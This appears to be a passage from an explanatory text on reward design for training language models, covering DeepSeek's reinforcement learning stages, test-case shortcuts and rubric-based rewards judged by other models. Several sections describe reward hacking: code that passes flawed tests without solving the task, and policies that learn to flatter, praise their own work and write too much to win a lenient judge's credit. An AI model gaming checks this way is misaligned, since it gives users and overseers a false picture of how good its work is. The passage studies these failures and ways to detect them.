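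Checkable rewards alone raised the AIME score by 15 points and did little for the preference scores. The last stage, which used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests, raised the preference scores and did little for AIME, although the Codeforces rating rose too. In both reinforcement learning stages, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of its words that were in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but people prefer text they can read, and a formula was enough to express that preference.

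DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, served as the expert for the helpfulness scores. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the order varied at random. The researchers averaged the four judgements, discarded close pairs, and kept 66,000. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. For safety, they labelled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe instead of comparing them.

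Only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in this stage used the preference-based rewards. DeepSeek had found that the helpfulness score kept rising with longer training while performance on Codeforces fell. The fall shows that the policy was losing reasoning ability, which is not quite the same as people liking its answers less. Discarding the close pairs may have contributed, since Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening arm failed after training without such comparisons.

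The jump in preference scores also calls for some caution. DeepSeek-V3 judged responses using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward model may have learned to prefer answers that score well on that test. The last stage also introduced new kinds of requests along with the new rewards, and the table does not show how much of the jump came from each.

### Passing the test without solving the problem

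A program that checks answers is still a proxy. Suppose the task is to write code that returns the largest of three numbers, and in every test case the largest number happens to come first. Code that always returns the first number passes. If the policy writes such code even once, training makes the policy more likely to write it again, just as training made the robot more likely to put its hand in front of the camera.

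DeepSeek's researchers removed invalid test cases and selected those that had exposed faults in incorrect programs. They also had a language model write generators for very large inputs to catch programs that are correct but too slow. These steps make the tests much harder to pass by accident, but they cannot rule out a shortcut that none of the earlier programs used.

A reward that checks only the final answer also gives full credit to a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out, and GRPO rewards the tokens containing the mistakes along with the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that penalises unsound steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

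*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two kinds of gaming. With checkable rewards, the policy mostly exploits explicit rules. When a language model judges the answers, the policy learns to flatter, praise its own work and write too much. The second kind is harder to detect because a long and confident answer may also be a good one, whereas someone who reads the code can see that it returns the first number.

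### Written rubrics

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer. For these, developers have tried to keep a numeric reward by writing a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model decide whether an answer meets each criterion. With w for the weight of a criterion, and c equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

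r = Σ w · c / Σ w

For a question about treating a minor burn, the rubric might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 |
| Says to cover it with a clean dressing | 0.7 |
| Mentions pain relief | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending ice or butter | 0.9 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the dressing scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. A checkable reward is the special case with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct".

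Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment they compared several sources of reward. When the reward came from a rubric, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
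| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model that had not seen a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model that had seen a reference answer | 35.9% |

The paper claims that even its weakest rubric version clearly beats scoring with a reference answer, but the gap in the table is 0.3 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from the knowledge in the reference answers, whether the judge uses it directly or through a rubric.

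Another weakness of the main HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the rewards during training and graded the final test. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would therefore have scored higher on the test too. A separate gain of up to 7 per cent on multiple-choice science questions is less vulnerable to this problem.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) looked for this kind of exploitation. The researchers trained the same model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and again with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the rubrics and all other settings the same. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the policy's judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that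 all three panel models rejected.

With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow. This affected performance on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

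Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied what the criterion required, or contained text on roughly the right topic. If the burn rubric had a single criterion for cooling and covering the burn, an answer that mentioned only cooling might pass.

Developers can watch for this during training by having a second, stronger judge grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a growing gap between the two judges' scores as the sign of exploitation, because a constant gap can come from a judge that is always 0.1 too generous. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure closely followed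 the panel's scores, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other in every run.

### Is a rubric score a reward or a judgement?

A rubric has the form of a reward. Each answer gets a number based on criteria and weights that someone fixed in advance, and anyone can read them and object, as a doctor could object to the factor of 5 in the radiotherapy formula. But a program can't check most of the criteria, so a judge has to read the answer and decide whether it meets each one. The judge is then a rater whose only scores are yes and no. In the version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall score, so even the weights only guide a rater.

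The experiment with two judges suggests that the judge's judgement matters a great deal. Both judges used the same rubrics, so changing the judge would have made no difference if the rubrics alone had defined the reward. A rubric is therefore closer to a true reward when its criteria leave less to judgement. "Gives the dose as 200 mg" is nearly a checkable reward, but "explains the risks clearly" requires the judge to form an opinion.

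A rubric, like any reward written in advance, can also leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while those that judged the same answers without it preferred the policy from before training. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A better judge cannot correct this by applying the same rubric more carefully. The judges without a rubric could mark the answers down for faults that no one had listed beforehand.
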